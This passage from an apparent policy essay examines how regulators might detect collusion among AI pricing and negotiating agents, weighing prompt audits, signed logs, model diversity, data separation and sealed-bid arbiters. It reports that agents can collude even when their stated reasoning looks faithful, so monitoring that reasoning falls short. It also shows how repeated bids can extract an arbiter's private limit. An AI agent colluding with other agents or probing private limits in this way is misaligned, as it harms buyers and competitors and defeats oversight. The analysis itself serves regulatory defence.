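The evidence for all three remedies comes from a few runs with one model. The main significance tests compare the two wordings with each other rather than comparing each remedy with doing nothing. Garra calls the results exploratory.

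### Records that prove the right thing

Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* argues that regulators check code and data but may overlook prompts. Fish and colleagues' results support this concern, since one sentence in the prompt changed prices substantially. But an auditor who only read the profit wording would find an ordinary request not to harm profitability. To learn its effect, they would have to run the agent in a simulated market, and repeat the test whenever the firm changed the model. Lee and Park (2026) conclude in *Faithful yet Collusive* that reading an agent's stated reasoning has not proved a sufficient safeguard by itself either.

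Signed records can prove more than a prompt can, but only about the matters they cover. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows this with a theoretical model in which both agents carry out fixed mandates but have different information.

Suppose a machine part costs its seller $40, and both principals have told their agents to split the gains equally. The seller's agent estimates that the part is worth $100 to the buyer, so it asks for $70. The buyer's agent estimates $80, so the most it will pay is $60. The agents don't trade, although both follow the same rule and, even on the lower estimate, any price between $40 and $80 would leave both sides better off.

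Evidence for the $100 estimate might help, such as data on how much similar buyers saved by using the part. A verified record that the seller's agent applied an equal split wouldn't help, because the buyer's agent doesn't dispute the rule. That record would help if both agents agreed on $100 but the buyer suspected the seller's agent of trying to take most of the gains.

Xie also finds that sellers may pay for too little verification. Suppose a record costs the seller $5, brings it $3 in extra profit and saves the buyer $4 in checking. Together they would gain $2, but the seller would lose $2, so it won't pay unless the buyer contributes. Sellers can pay for too much verification when the evidence helps them charge a customer more.

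For the furniture makers, a signed mandate would show only what each company had asked its agent to do. An investigator would need a record of the messages, with reliable proof of which company's agent sent each one. Signed requests, which some shops already accept, could provide that proof. But even a complete log on one platform can't rule out that the agents also talked elsewhere.

It also matters who can read the logs. If competing firms could read each other's logs, their agents would see any secret discount at once, and undercutting would become less attractive. It would be safer for an independent auditor to hold the logs and open them only for an investigation, but that would put many companies' confidential terms in one place, where a leak could do a lot of damage.

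### Different models and separate data

A rule that competitors must use different models might do little to prevent collusion, judging by the experiments that mixed models. If one model is clearly the best at forecasting demand, the rule would also force some firms to use a worse one, and a market with eight sellers might not have eight suitable suppliers. Keeping competitors' private data apart, as the RealPage settlement tries to do, at least for recent data, seems a better first step, since it leaves each firm free to choose its model.

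### Arbiters that compare sealed limits

A neutral arbiter that compares sealed limits, like the one in Cognizant's hotel demonstration, could reduce agents' need to trust each other. Scaling Trust, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, aims more broadly to let agents negotiate securely for people who don't trust each other. Cognizant was demonstrating its own design, and there is no evidence yet of how arbiters perform in a real market.

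An arbiter can still reveal the limits it is supposed to keep private. If it sets the price halfway between the two limits, a hotel that entered $100 and gets $140 can work out that the traveller entered $180, and may remember this in later deals. An arbiter that answers only yes or no reveals limits more slowly. But if a hotel knows that the traveller's limit is between $0 and $100 and can keep trying new bids, it can halve the range with each answer and find the limit to within a dollar after seven. The arbiter would have to restrict the number of attempts, which would also stop some honest negotiators from improving their offers.

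With an arbiter, the three furniture makers would not need to haggle by message, but they could still agree on a limit beforehand. If all three entered exactly $9 month after month, the arbiter could see a pattern that no single workshop could, and report it to a competition authority. But an arbiter that knows every buyer's limit is also well placed to run a cartel, particularly if the buyers pay for the arbiter.
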